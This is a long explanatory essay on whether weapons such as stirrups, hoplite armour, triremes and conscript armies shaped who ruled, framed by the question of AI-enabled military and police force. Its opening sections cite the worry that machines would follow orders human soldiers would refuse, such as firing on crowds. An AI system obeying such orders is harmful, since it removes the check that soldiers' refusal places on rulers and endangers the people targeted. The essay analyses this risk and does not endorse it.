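# Could AI-enabled force reshape political structures as past military technologies did?

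## How weapons might decide who rules

Historians and social scientists have long argued that the weapons of an age help decide who governs it. Aristotle linked cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy and galleys to radical democracy (Hariri and Wingender, 2025, *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*). Later writers made similar claims about knights, gunpowder and conscript armies. Many of these claims rest on the idea that rulers shared power because they needed many people to fight. AI-enabled force is military or police power in which AI systems do work that soldiers, officers or police once did. If the idea is right, such force raises the practical question of what happens when rulers no longer need so many people.

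Who rules can change in two ways. Centralisation moves control of armed force, taxation and law from local powers to one government. Enfranchisement extends political rights, above all the vote, to people who lacked them. A king who uses cannon to destroy his barons' castles centralises his realm without enfranchising anyone, so evidence that a weapon caused one change is not evidence that it caused the other.

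### Orwell's rule and Andreski's ratio

The best-known general rule comes from George Orwell's newspaper essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945. Orwell expected despotism where the leading weapon was expensive or hard to make, and thought ordinary people stood a chance where almost anyone could make or buy it. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones, based on how easy they were to obtain. Almost any country could produce an eighteenth-century musket, and the later breech-loading rifle, though harder to build, was cheap and easy to smuggle. Only three or four countries could build an atom bomb, which he feared would leave subject peoples with no power to revolt. He granted that the rule had exceptions, and he thought a simple weapon helps the weak only until someone finds a way to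 counter it.

The rule conflates two relationships, one between a state and its own people and one between a strong country and a weak one. Orwell's examples of peoples whom the rifle helped fight for independence include the Abyssinians, who lived under an emperor. Rifles could help them keep out a foreign power without giving peasants any say in their own government.

A weapon's price doesn't determine how many people are needed to use it. This distinction mattered less in 1945, since every cheap rifle needed a rifleman. A cheap weapon that needed no operator would count as democratic under Orwell's rule, but a government could buy hundreds of thousands of them and send its soldiers home.

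In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the share of a population under arms. A country of ten million with 200,000 people under arms has a ratio of 2 per cent. Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog essay on the book, quotes his premise that military organisation shapes society mainly by distributing "the ability to use violence". The more widely a society spreads that ability, the smaller the expected gap between its top and bottom. Andreski treated the concentration of power separately, expecting it where attack has the advantage over defence.

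Andreski's prediction about equality came with conditions that people who cite the ratio often omit. According to Stokes-Avery, in *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power*, a paper on conscription and citizenship, Andreski thought that military build-up sometimes reduces inequality and sometimes increases it. Much depends on who supplies the equipment. A large army of men who bring their own arms makes a society more equal, while a large army in the state's pay makes it less equal. Andreski also classed armed forces by their subordination (how strictly they obey a chain of command) and their cohesion, and he thought democracy was most likely where the ratio is high and the other two are low. A modern conscript army, which the state arms, drills and commands from one centre, meets the first of these conditions but hardly meets the other two.

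Social equality is also not the same as the vote. When critics complained that conscription had not produced democracy, Andreski replied that it had at least fostered egalitarian reforms. Stokes-Avery, who is sympathetic to the theory, applies it only to regimes that already have some democratic institutions, because it is easy to think of rulers who demanded heavy sacrifices and gave little back. That restriction is sensible, but it means the theory cannot explain where the first democratic institutions came from.

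Some people doubt that the number of fighters is the right thing to count. A reader commenting on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay about military technology and the future of democracy, argued that rights go to a class of skilled fighters large enough that a ruler has to consult it, and prosperous and organised enough to press its demands. Masses of untrained, interchangeable peasants do not win rights, in this reader's view. On this view, the political effect of a 5 per cent ratio depends heavily on who makes up the 5 per cent, and could be large or nonexistent.

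### Three channels

People can gain power from a ruler's need for them in three separate ways, and treating these as one causes much confusion.

The foreign-war channel is the most familiar. A ruler with dangerous enemies needs soldiers, and they can ask for something in return, such as land, pay or, in the best-known version, the vote. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of explanations for the rise of democracy, gives this channel more weight than the fear of revolt. It infers that a state with automated forces would no longer have to offer political rights in exchange for conscription. Weapons can reduce the demand for soldiers. Hariri and Wingender report from their earlier work that, at a given level of military spending, states with more advanced arms tend to have fewer military personnel.

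In the revolt channel, subjects who never serve in the army can still threaten to overthrow the government. The threat depends on how many soldiers it takes to put down a given number of rebels, and Hariri and Wingender point out that some formal models of dictatorship include this number. Better weapons let each soldier put down more rebels, so the ruler needs fewer soldiers and the dictatorship lasts longer. Liberty and Power recounts that Andreski expected something similar in 1954, when he wrote that the growing superiority of organised forces over unarmed populations would make it fairly easy to hold down the whole world.

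It is less clear how much the fear of revolt has contributed to democracy. Von Knebel finds little correlation around the world between a heavily armed citizenry and democratic government, and concludes that fear of removal was probably not the driving force behind modern democracy. It would be premature to rule out the idea on that evidence alone. Its defenders answer that rebels don't need to be able to win, as long as crushing them would do the government serious damage. The correlation also seems a weak test for the early nineteenth century, when the gap between a household's gun and an army's was much narrower than it is now. Von Knebel's own review cites the British prime minister Earl Grey, who reportedly said his electoral reform was meant to prevent the need for a revolution.

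Soldiers, police and officials can defect, either by refusing a ruler's orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd, or by going over to the other side. Defection can bring down a ruler who has no foreign enemies and whose subjects own no weapons. In a passage from "On Violence" reproduced in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She named robot soldiers as one development that might change this. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raises the same possibility for the near future, with machines that follow orders human soldiers would balk at.

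All three channels are part of a wider condition, dependence on cooperation, which is how much a ruler needs many people to fight, police, pay taxes or work willingly in order to stay in power. The military part may not be the largest. Von Knebel thinks automating ordinary labour, and the inequality that could follow, threatens democracies more than automating armies does.

A single weapon can push the channels in opposite directions. Suppose a kingdom of one million people keeps an army of 10,000 pikemen. Putting down a rising of 20,000 people in the capital takes one pikeman for every five rebels, or 4,000 men. Then every kingdom in the region buys a newly invented rapid-firing gun. A crew of five can now disperse 500 rebels, so 40 crews, or 200 men, can put down the same rising. On the frontier, however, both sides have the gun and dig in, and holding the line takes 60,000 men.

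The people have gained power through the foreign-war channel, because the king now needs six times as many soldiers, which raises the participation ratio from 1 per cent to 6, and he will probably have to offer those men something. They have lost nearly all their power through the revolt channel, because a crowd that once tied down 4,000 soldiers now ties down 200. The king is also in less danger from soldiers refusing orders. He used to need the obedience of 40 per cent of his army to hold the capital, and now he needs one soldier in 300, whom he can pick and pay with care. His new worry is that the 60,000 conscripts might march home with their guns and side with the crowd, in which case the 200 would not save him. Whether his subjects end up freer depends on how likely a foreign war is and on who keeps the guns afterwards. Orwell's rule is based on the cost of the gun, so it is not enough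 to predict the outcome.

Automation could also leave governments with less need for their people but more reason to fear them. Von Knebel expects automation to reduce governments' need for soldiers, but also considers a future in which autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, spread to groups outside the state.

### What a causal claim has to show

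Technological determinism is the view that a technology by itself brings about a particular social or political order. Max Weber took this view when he wrote that medieval knights made feudal organisation "inevitable", and the historian Lynn White traced the knights to the stirrup. Feudalism is a disputed label for an order in which warriors held land and local authority in return for military service. A weaker claim, which requires less proof from historians, is that a weapon makes an order possible without making it inevitable.

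One society that had the weapon but never developed the order is enough to refute the deterministic claim, but not the weaker one. Evidence against the weaker claim would be a society that developed the order without the weapon. Orwell wrote only of what ages "tend" to be, so his claim falls somewhere between the two, and judging it requires many cases.

Any version of the claim requires the weapon to come before the political change, which is hard to check. In early Greek cities, Scheidel (2005), in *Military commitments and political bargaining in ancient Greece*, found that popular government came before ambitious naval campaigns in one place, after a victory in another, and after crushing defeats in several more. Long delays are also a problem for the claim. Another commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* observed that pikemen, longbowmen and gunpowder had convincingly challenged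 the mounted knight by about 1500, and asked where the democracy was. Defenders can appeal to a lag, as the German historian Otto Hintze did when he wrote, in a line that Stokes-Avery quotes, that public duties lead to public rights "in the long run". But a theory that allows a lag of any length will pass every test of timing, so passing them does little to support it.

If weapons decide who rules, places with the same weapon should also have changed in similar ways. In Hariri and Wingender's data, which record when each state adopted 29 kinds of arms between 1816 and 2023, only a few states still lacked the breech-loading rifle by 1870. Those that had it ranged from republics to absolute monarchies. Russia adopted a magazine rifle in 1891 and produced two million within five years, a decade before it had an elected national parliament. Orwell could fairly answer that he meant rifles held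 by the people, not by the tsar's regiments. But then the political effect depends on who holds the weapon, and politics plays a large part in deciding that.

Evidence from city-states is hard to reconcile with any simple link between mass military service and political rights. Scheidel looked at 38 city-state cultures from the past 5,000 years and found usable information on military recruitment for 20. In 16 of them, ordinary men had at some point fought in large numbers. Of those 16, 44 per cent were monarchies, 38 per cent had mixed constitutions and 19 per cent were oligarchic republics. Scheidel concluded that high mobilisation had more to do with being a city-state than with the type of regime. However, only four cultures in the sample had low mobilisation, which is too few for a firm contrast. Regime type may also miss some political gains, since a king could make concessions to his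 soldiers and remain king.

The hardest problem is the direction of cause, because governments also shape their armies. A government may arm its subjects if it trusts them and look elsewhere for soldiers if it fears them. Stokes-Avery relates that Latin American elites worried about the power military service would give the people, and often turned to foreign mercenaries. A historian who noticed only that armies drawn from a small part of the population went together with rule by a few could easily mistake the effect for the cause. Researchers have ways of dealing with this. For example, in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) checked that great powers had not built railways simply because they were already planning for mass war.

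Some evidence suggests that a state's domestic politics is not the main source of its weapons. *Rise of the war machines*, a study of pre-industrial societies across almost 10,000 years, found that world population, contact between regions, and earlier advances such as iron-working and horse riding predicted military technology well, while a state's own population, territory and sophistication of government played no major role in predicting it. This makes it less likely that particular kinds of state invented the weapons that suited them. States may still have chosen armies to fit their politics, since a ruler who gets guns from abroad still decides who carries them.

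War itself could explain political changes that seem to result from new weapons. After controlling for lasting differences between countries, Hariri and Wingender found that states at war within ten years of a weapon's invention adopted it about two and a half years sooner, and states whose neighbour had adopted it in that time did so about three years sooner. Wars also raise taxes and discredit governments. The same war can therefore lead a state to adopt both a new weapon and a new constitution. To separate the weapon's effects from the war's, historians have to find places that fought without the weapon or acquired it in peacetime.

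## Stirrups, heavy cavalry and the origins of feudalism

The best-known claim that a weapon created a ruling class concerns the mounted knight. In 1887 the German legal historian Heinrich Brunner traced feudalism to Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, until his death in 741. Martel beat a Muslim army near Poitiers in 732, but Brunner thought the battle showed that Frankish foot soldiers were weak. In his account, Martel decided he needed cavalry and supported it with grants of land, much of it taken from the Church. Such seizures did happen, and Fordham University's collection of medieval documents lists a decree of 743, the Capitulary of Lestinnes, on taking church property for military purposes.

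Lynn White Jr., an American historian of technology, kept most of Brunner's theory in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) but changed the motive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Student Book Review* (2016) explains that White doubted the Muslim threat was serious enough to make Martel reorganise a whole society and risk losing the Church's support. *The Stirrup Controversy* (Sloan, 1994) quotes White's verdict that Brunner's structure of hypotheses stood "save its keystone". White replaced that keystone with the stirrup, which he thought had reached the Franks in Martel's lifetime.

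The argument continues that a rider without stirrups has to strike with the strength of his arm, since a heavy collision could knock him off his horse. Stirrups brace him, so he can clamp ("couch") a lance under his arm and hit with the weight of the galloping horse, a technique historians call mounted shock combat. Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* recounts that White credited Martel with seeing this in the 730s, before his contemporaries, and switching from foot soldiers to horsemen. Horses, armour and years of training cost more than an ordinary free farmer could afford, so, the argument goes, Martel gave his horsemen land to live on. They became a class of full-time fighters who ruled the people who fed them, and Martel's descendants, the Carolingian kings, spread the arrangement over much of Europe.

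### The price of a horseman

White put the cost of one man's equipment at about 20 oxen, or the plough-teams of ten peasant families. *Barriers to Economic Growth in the Medieval Economy* (Munro, 2013) gives the same figure for an English knight of around 1300. Some Frankish prices survive in a law code, the *Lex Ribuaria*, which valued body armour at 12 solidi, a sword with its scabbard at 7, a helmet at 6, leg armour at 6, and a shield and lance together at 2, according to *Carolingian Arms and Armor in the Ninth Century* (Coupland, 1990). A horse at 12 solidi brings the total to 45. *Caballus et Caballarius in Medieval Warfare* (Bachrach, 1988) puts a war horse at four oxen, so an ox was worth about 3 solidi and the whole outfit about 15 oxen. That is somewhat less than White's figure but still far more than one farmer could afford.

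However, few Carolingian horsemen owned the full set of equipment. Charlemagne, Martel's grandson, expected a horseman to bring a shield, a lance, a long sword and a short one, and in 806 he also asked for a bow. Royal vassals with twelve or more peasant holdings had to own body armour, but Coupland thinks only the wealthy could afford it. Count Eccard of Mâcon left only one coat of armour in his will. A horse, a long sword, a shield and a lance together cost 21 solidi, the price of seven oxen. White's figure of 20 oxen therefore applies to the richest horsemen, not the typical one.

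Feeding a war horse was a heavier burden than buying one. Bachrach calculates that a 1,300-pound war horse ate about 12 pounds of grain a day, or 4,370 pounds a year. In much of Europe before the Crusades, farmers harvested only about two grains for each one they sowed, and they had to save half the harvest for seed. Feeding one horse therefore took the surplus grain of about nine farm workers, plus the labour of a tenth to supply hay and straw. At that rate, the 2,000 to 3,000 war horses that William of Normandy gathered to invade England in 1066 used up the surplus of 20,000 to 30,000 workers. By the thirteenth century, yields had improved enough that two workers, rather than nine, could supply one horse's grain.

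An army of this kind needs many people to work and very few to fight, and Andreski expected the gap between the top and bottom of society to be widest under that condition. Even the figures from Bachrach, who had been White's most thorough critic since 1970, support the claim that cavalry was expensive. The problems with White's argument are in its other steps.

### Stirrups, lances and foot soldiers

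The historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton made the first strong attack on White in a joint review in 1963. Hilton criticized White's separate chapter on the plough, while Sawyer dealt with the stirrup and accused White of technological determinism. He argued that the stirrup made a new way of fighting possible, not inevitable. Hemming notes, for example, that the Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but did not use them against the Normans at Hastings in 1066.

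Sawyer's objection still allows the stirrup to have been a necessary condition. Two 1970 articles, by Donald Bullough and by Bachrach, did more damage to White's argument because they challenged his evidence. Bachrach argued that Martel's armies had made little use of the stirrup. Later work has mostly agreed. Hemming quotes the military historian Matthew Bennett, who concluded in 1995 from pictorial evidence that the stirrup came into use in the West no earlier than the mid-ninth century. If that is right, Martel and his sons were granting land long before the stirrups that supposedly made the grants necessary came into use.

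Archaeology, which White relied on, can't fully settle when the Franks adopted the stirrup. Most early medieval weapons come from graves, and Coupland points out that the Franks stopped burying goods with their dead west of the Rhine around 700 and east of it by the middle of the century. The best source of finds therefore disappears during the decades in question. This makes the shortage of Frankish stirrups weaker evidence against White than it first appears, but the shortage also means he had little evidence for his own argument.

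Experiments give clearer evidence on whether a lancer needs stirrups. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, spent years reconstructing a Roman cavalry saddle, whose four horns grip the rider. The historian and horsewoman Ann Hyland then tried one on her own horse. According to Hemming, their work showed conclusively that a rider can thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. Sloan adds that armoured cavalry had fought effectively for centuries before the Franks had stirrups. He also mentions an ancient description of a lance hung from straps around the horse, so the rider only had to guide it. Stirrups were still useful. Munro reports Bachrach's view that they merely let a rider lean to either side without falling off, but remarks that this sounds like a considerable advantage.

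The couched lance, the centre of White's military argument, appears far too late to support it. Coupland cites a study by D. J. A. Ross, who found no picture of it from before the eleventh century. Carolingian artists drew horsemen throwing their spears or stabbing upwards and downwards with them, and the Bayeux Tapestry, from about 1080, still shows some Norman riders fighting this way. Pictures are imperfect evidence because artists often copied older models. But Coupland shows that Carolingian artists drew the swords, shields and spears of their own day accurately, so they would probably also have recorded a revolution in how men used the lance.

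The pictures match an eyewitness account by Nithard, a grandson of Charlemagne, who watched cavalry exercises near Verdun in 842. Two groups of riders charged each other at full speed, but before they met, one side pretended to flee, then turned to chase its pursuers. Bachrach notes that the men brandished their spears overhand and never made contact. They were practising discipline and the feigned retreat, which he considers the most important cavalry tactic of the Middle Ages.

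Cavalry also mattered less in Carolingian war than White supposed. Sieges were the most common and most important major operations, and horsemen did little in them beyond cutting off supplies and messages. Pitched battles were rare, and commanders often told their horsemen to fight them on foot. In 782, Frankish riders charged a line of Saxon foot soldiers in the Süntel mountains, each man galloping as fast as he could, and the Saxons killed almost all of them. A century later, the Franks had so little faith in their cavalry against Viking infantry that they built fortifications instead of offering battle.

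One episode from Bachrach's account partly supports White. In 891 King Arnulf attacked a Viking camp across a swamp by the river Dyle and ordered his men off their horses. A chronicler said that Arnulf hesitated first because the Franks were not used to advancing on foot step by step. By then, better-off Frankish warriors seem to have thought of themselves as horsemen. This fits the gradual rise of cavalry over several generations that the French historian Philippe Contamine proposed in 1980, but not a sudden decision by Martel.

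### Why power went to local lords

Even if cavalry had risen as White described, Frankish society could have produced the cavalry rather than the other way around. The German military historian Hans Delbrück argued in 1900 that good infantry depends on men who will subordinate themselves to a group, as Roman legionaries did. Frankish warriors, he thought, wanted to fight as individual heroes, so they naturally took to the horse, which made each of them more formidable and raised them above the unarmed population. Sloan describes this as a society of strongmen choosing the weapon that suited them. The theory relies heavily on ideas about national character that few historians would now accept, but it has the advantage over White's of not requiring a new device in the 730s.

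White's theory also does not explain why a horseman should judge the peasants on his land or pass the land to his sons. The cost of a war horse explains only why he needed an income, which in a society with little coin would usually come from land. A ruler can pay a soldier from an estate and keep the courts and taxes for himself.

Other explanations deal with this better. Several military historians in Sloan's survey link feudalism to the Viking and Magyar raids of the ninth and tenth centuries. Royal armies took too long to arrive, so people turned to whoever could defend them locally. Munro adds that Frankish kings divided their realms among their sons, who then fought one another, and that lords often protected villages "Mafia style" from the lords themselves. Morillo (2003), in *A “Feudal Mutation”?*, emphasises private castles, whose spread led noble families to reorganise around local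 strongholds. In all these accounts, central government weakened first, and mounted warriors benefited as a result.

The history of the Carolingian empire supports the same conclusion. Charlemagne used armoured cavalry and land grants to rule much of western Europe. After his son died in 840, the heirs split the empire into three and civil wars followed. The Franks fought on horseback during both the empire's unification and its break-up, so cavalry alone can't explain why it broke up.

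### Whether feudalism was one system

Other critics doubt that feudalism was a single thing that the stirrup could have caused. Elizabeth A. R. Brown made this case in a 1974 article, *The Tyranny of a Construct*, and Susan Reynolds developed it twenty years later in *Fiefs and Vassals*. Morillo, who draws on both, explains that eighteenth-century reformers coined the word "feudalism" to attack the privileges of the French aristocracy. Marxist historians later applied it to any society in which landlords lived off peasants, which covers most civilisations before industrialisation. Military historians used it more narrowly, for an arrangement in which a lord gave a vassal land (a fief) in return for a fixed term of service.

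That bargain is far too neat for the early Middle Ages. Between 900 and 1100, the Latin words for "fief" and "vassal" had vague and shifting meanings, and many men fought for pay even when they also owed service for land. Lawyers turned these informal arrangements into formal rules about service and inheritance only in the twelfth century and later. If so, Brunner and White were looking in the eighth century for the origin of a system that took shape some four hundred years later.

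Despite this criticism, historians still have to explain how armed men with land gained power over western European peasants and, for a time, a good deal of independence from kings, whatever they call the result. But because no single system began at one moment, there is less reason to expect that a single invention caused these changes.

### What remains of White's theory

In 2003 the historian Alex Roland published a reassessment, *Once More into the Stirrups*. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Roland granted that White had a problem with determinism but thought that critics had largely misread him and overlooked his careful qualifications. White had written, in the same chapter, that a new device opens a door without compelling anyone to go through it. This is a fair answer to Sawyer, but it does not answer Bachrach, because a device that hardly anyone in Martel's army adopted cannot explain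 Martel's land grants.

A more modest claim that does not depend on the stirrup survives all these criticisms. Full-time warriors with expensive horses and equipment need someone to support them, and a ruler who cannot raise enough in taxes will probably support them with land. Later European history is consistent with this. Morillo notes that as Europe grew richer and used more coin, rulers increasingly paid for service in money instead of land. These later knights needed at least as much support as their predecessors, but their lords had more ways to provide it.

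The Byzantine empire had stirrups and heavy cavalry but did not develop feudalism. Sloan reports that a Byzantine military manual mentioned stirrups in the early seventh century, about a hundred years before Martel, and that the Byzantines had fully armoured lancers. But the emperor collected taxes in gold and used them to pay soldiers' salaries. Some soldiers held land, but Morillo points out that the government kept control of it and gave them no authority over the farmers. This refutes the deterministic version of White's theory and supports the view that expensive cavalry leads to powerful local lords only where the state is too weak to pay for it in another way.

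Rulers could also avoid depending on their own warrior class by finding fighters elsewhere. Byzantine emperors after 900 increasingly replaced native units led by aristocrats with foreign mercenaries, whom they expected to be more loyal. The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled much of the Islamic world from Iraq, built their armies around slave soldiers, many of them Turks from the steppe. In China, the emperors of the Song dynasty (from 960) designed their forces more for political reliability than for success in battle. Warriors lost standing in all three places during the same centuries that they gained it in western Europe. A class of skilled fighters seems to win political power from a ruler only if he has no other source of soldiers.

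Japan is the other place where historians have often found feudalism, and its warriors gained authority after about 1150. They also rode horses, but Morillo warns against attributing their rise to this. Japanese terms for fighting men distinguished social classes, not ways of fighting, and European knights also often fought on foot. He argues that the knights' social position gave them military dominance, not the reverse.

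### Horse warfare and large empires

Outside western Europe, scholars have credited horses with nearly the opposite political effect. *Rise of the war machines* describes the theory of a "Cavalry Revolution", in which people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas combined riding with powerful bows and iron-tipped arrows. Their raids pushed the farming societies to the south to adopt cavalry, armour, crossbows and better fortifications. Supporters think this pressure also produced larger and more complex states, and many of the great Eurasian empires did arise along the edge of the steppe.

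Part of the contrast may come from what it took to feed a horse. Bachrach distinguishes the big, grain-fed war horses of western Europe from the small ponies of the Huns, which lived on grass. A Frankish warrior needed ten people to feed his mount, while a steppe herder needed pasture, and Morillo notes that western Europe could support far fewer horses than the steppe could. Cavalry was therefore the weapon of a small elite in western Europe and of a much larger share of men on the steppe. A theory that treats cavalry as one weapon with one political effect will miss this difference.

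*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin et al., 2021) is the largest statistical study of how such technologies spread. The team recorded which societies occupied 35 small regions, from the Paris Basin to Hawaii, at the turn of each century. This gave them 373 societies, from independent villages to empires. They checked each society for 46 military technologies, including metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications, and combined the results into a single score. They then tested which conditions in one century predicted a region's score in the next.

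A region's own earlier score was by far the best predictor. Among the other predictors, the spread of iron-working and cavalry, which the team combined into one measure, had the largest effect. A region one standard deviation higher on that measure scored 0.047 standard deviations higher a century later, other things being equal. The figure was 0.039 for world population and 0.027 for closeness to the Silk Routes. These effects are small, but they add up because regions mostly kept the technologies they had. Metals and animals also counted towards the score, which might have made the result circular, but the findings were essentially the same when the team removed both and reran the test.

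The study measures how advanced a society's weapons were, not who ruled it, so it cannot show whether cavalry produced lords or emperors. Turchin and colleagues leave the effects of weapons on equality and citizens' rights to future research. They did find that weapons scores were more closely correlated with the size and sophistication of states than with time. Those traits did not predict a state's later weapons, but this does not show that weapons built the states. The study did not test that, and trade and contact with neighbours could have encouraged both.

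Its data are also too coarse for White's question, because they record the Paris Basin only once a century, in 700, 800 and 900. Martel's land grants fall between the first two dates, and the break-up of Charlemagne's empire between the last two.

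## Mass infantry in Greece and in Warring States China

In Greece, heavy infantry and later oared warships replaced aristocratic horsemen as the main force in war, and Athens became a democracy. In China, peasant infantry replaced nobles in chariots, but the state of Qin became an autocracy with an unusually tight hold on its people. If costly horses helped a small warrior class gain power, armies of foot soldiers should have spread power more widely, but of these two states only Athens fits that prediction.

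### Aristotle and the hoplites

Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that after the early Greek kings, the men who fought also governed. At first these were horsemen, because heavy infantry is of little use unless it fights in formation, which the Greeks had not yet learned to do. As cities grew and heavy infantry became stronger, more men gained a share in government. A Greek heavy infantryman, called a hoplite, carried a large round shield and a thrusting spear and fought in a phalanx, a block of men several ranks deep.

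This widening had limits. Aristotle linked cavalry to strong oligarchy, but he still expected a second kind of oligarchy where the land suited heavy infantry, because hoplite service suited the rich better than the poor. He called only light-armed troops and the navy wholly democratic. He also warned that light-armed men tend to beat cavalry and hoplites in civil fighting, so an oligarchy that recruits them from the poor creates a force against itself. He advised oligarchs to train their own sons as light-armed troops.

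Aristotle lived some three hundred years after the change he described, and very little writing survives from the time of the change. Modern historians have nonetheless built a much more detailed theory on the same idea. Kagan and Viggiano (2013), in *Men of bronze*, trace the theory to the nineteenth-century English historian George Grote. Its best-known recent defender is Victor Davis Hanson. In Hanson's version, independent farmers bought their own arms and stood shoulder to shoulder in the phalanx, where noble birth gave no advantage. Aristocrats could not fill the ranks alone, so in his account they had to share power with the farmers.

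Critics dispute almost every step of this argument. Hans van Wees and Peter Krentz think the fighting changed slowly. They argue that early hoplites fought in fairly loose order, with archers and stone-throwers among them, and that close formations made up only of hoplites did not develop until around the time of the Persian Wars, in the early fifth century. If they are right, there was no sudden military revolution to set off a political one. Van Wees also doubts that the early hoplites were ordinary farmers. He thinks most were landowners rich enough to have others work their fields, and that working farmers joined them in large numbers only in the late sixth century. The archaeologist Lin Foxhall found little trace of small farmers in surveys of the Greek countryside for the period when they were supposedly transforming politics.

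Hanson and these three critics all wrote chapters for *Men of Bronze*, which grew out of a 2008 conference. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, the contributors sharpened their differences instead of reaching a consensus. In his review, *Kagan and Viggiano, Men of Bronze*, Osborne (2014) complained that they commented on one another's scholarship more than on the evidence. He reports that they did agree that hoplites' armour varied from the start and that only about one in ten wore a bronze breastplate. This helps the traditional theory in one respect, since more farmers could afford to serve if they needed only a shield and a spear. But it also makes hoplites harder to treat as a single class with shared political demands.

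Hanson's theory also does not easily explain cities that relied on hoplites but stayed oligarchic. Sparta had the most feared hoplites in Greece but kept two kings and a powerful council of elders, and its citizens lived off the labour of helots, an unfree population that greatly outnumbered them. Thebes and Corinth also fought with hoplites and had oligarchic governments for long periods. At most, hoplite warfare extended power from the horse-owning families to the better-off farmers, as Aristotle thought. Even in that case, cause and effect may be reversed, since a city that already gave its farmers a stake could probably persuade more of them to fight.

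### Who rowed the Athenian fleet

Athens went much further than this, and an ancient critic of its democracy, whom scholars call the Old Oligarch, offered an explanation in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a pamphlet wrongly attributed to Xenophon. *The Old Oligarch* (2012) says the pamphlet probably dates from between 446 and 424 BCE, but Antigone's *The Artistry of 'The Old Oligarch'* (2026) says nobody knows who he was, when he lived or why he wrote. He disliked the constitution but thought it made sense. He argued that the poor were right to have more than the rich because they manned the ships and gave the city its strength, far more than the hoplites and nobles did. It therefore seemed fair that everyone should share in public office and be free to speak.

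Athens needed its poor citizens to row its warships. A trireme, the standard warship, had about 170 oarsmen, so a fleet of 200 needed 34,000. Estimates of the number of adult male citizens in fifth-century Athens run from about 30,000 to 60,000. If a third of them served as hoplites or horsemen, the higher estimate leaves 40,000 men, 85 per cent of whom would have had to row to fill every bench. The lower estimate leaves only 20,000, which is 14,000 too few even if all of them rowed. The Old Oligarch mentions that Athens appointed 400 trierarchs a year, rich men who each sponsored a trireme. Crewing 400 ships would have taken 68,000 oarsmen, more than even the higher estimate of citizens, so the city can't have sent them all to sea at once.

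Athens therefore depended on non-citizens as well as citizens. The Old Oligarch wrote that the fleet needed metics, free foreigners living in the city, and that a man who was often at sea learned to row, as did his slave. Citizens, metics and slaves could do the same work, but only the citizens could vote. He also complained that nobody could hit a slave or a metic in Athens, and that naval power made it necessary to let slaves earn money and eventually go free. He was probably exaggerating, but his complaints suggest that rowing could improve how the city treated a man without making him a citizen.

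Athens's citizen rowers had the advantage of an existing assembly. Cleisthenes had given the city its popular institutions in 508 BCE, about 25 years before it built its great fleet, so the fleet cannot have created the democracy, though it may well have strengthened it. Aristotle thought the naval crowd strengthened the democracy after winning the battle of Salamis against Persia in 480. But he also noted that the same war raised the prestige of the Areopagus, an aristocratic council, which then tightened the constitution. The war strengthened both sides in Athenian politics, and further political struggle decided between them.

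A city also did not have to give its rowers political rights. Aristotle saw no reason for rowers to be citizens, and cited Heraclea, a modest city that manned a large fleet with its serfs and farm labourers. In Athens, where the poor did have political power, the Old Oligarch observed that they sought the offices that paid a salary but left the posts of general and cavalry commander to influential men, because a bad commander could endanger everyone.

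### Conscription in Qin

Before the fifth century BCE, Chinese rulers relied on nobles who fought from chariots. *The State*, a study of early Chinese government, describes how a ruler and his senior warriors ran war and diplomacy together, with only a modest palace staff. In the Warring States period (453–221 BCE), a handful of large states fought one another for survival. According to *Shang Yang and The Book of Lord Shang* (Pines, 2024), the crossbow and other new weapons prompted rulers to replace chariots with masses of peasant conscripts, and iron tools raised the harvests that fed them. Campaigns grew longer and crueller, and officials had to learn how to supply and motivate the whole male population.

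Qin, in the west, went furthest. Shang Yang, an aristocrat from a tiny state who had failed to advance in a larger one, won the confidence of Qin's ruler in 359 BCE and became his chief minister. Some of the reforms later writers credited to him probably began before he arrived, and many matured only after his death in 338. *The Book of Lord Shang*, which he and his followers wrote over more than a century, is a work of advocacy, not a record of how Qin worked. But excavated legal documents confirm that the system of military ranks central to the book was real.

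The system began with a register of households, in which officials recorded births and deaths so they knew how many men a district could send. Before the reforms, nobles could shelter their dependants from taxes and conscription. The reformers wanted to tax rich households by the number of people they fed and to double their conscription duties, which would force the hangers-on to farm for a living.

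The state also rewarded soldiers with promotion. Most men, whatever their birth, could rise through twenty ranks (at first there were fewer). One enemy head earned one promotion and five acres of land, according to LibreTexts' *Earned Social Rank*. Pines adds that a rank could also bring slaves to work the land and the right to buy off certain punishments. An heir normally received a rank one or two steps below his father's, but if the father died in battle, the heir received his full rank.

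The punishments were just as systematic. Soldiers served in squads of five, under a system that made people answer for one another's crimes. In an imagined scene in *The Book of Lord Shang*, fathers and wives warn the men they send off that if a soldier disobeys orders, his family will die with him, and that a deserter will find nowhere to hide. Hui, in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, puts the armies that Qin could raise at several hundred thousand men, perhaps ten times the number of oarsmen in 200 Athenian ships.

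These foot soldiers displaced the old aristocracy more thoroughly than hoplites did in most Greek cities. Pines concludes that the ranks broke the nobles' monopoly on power and made society much more mobile. But the power the nobles lost went to the state, which now largely determined each man's status. The reformers intended this, and they attacked merchants, artisans and travelling scholars because these occupations offered other routes to wealth and respect. They called anyone who gained honour without holding a rank a "villain". Qin's soldiers gained land and standing but no vote, and they had few sources of income or prestige independent of the government.

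### Whether Chinese rulers bargained with their subjects

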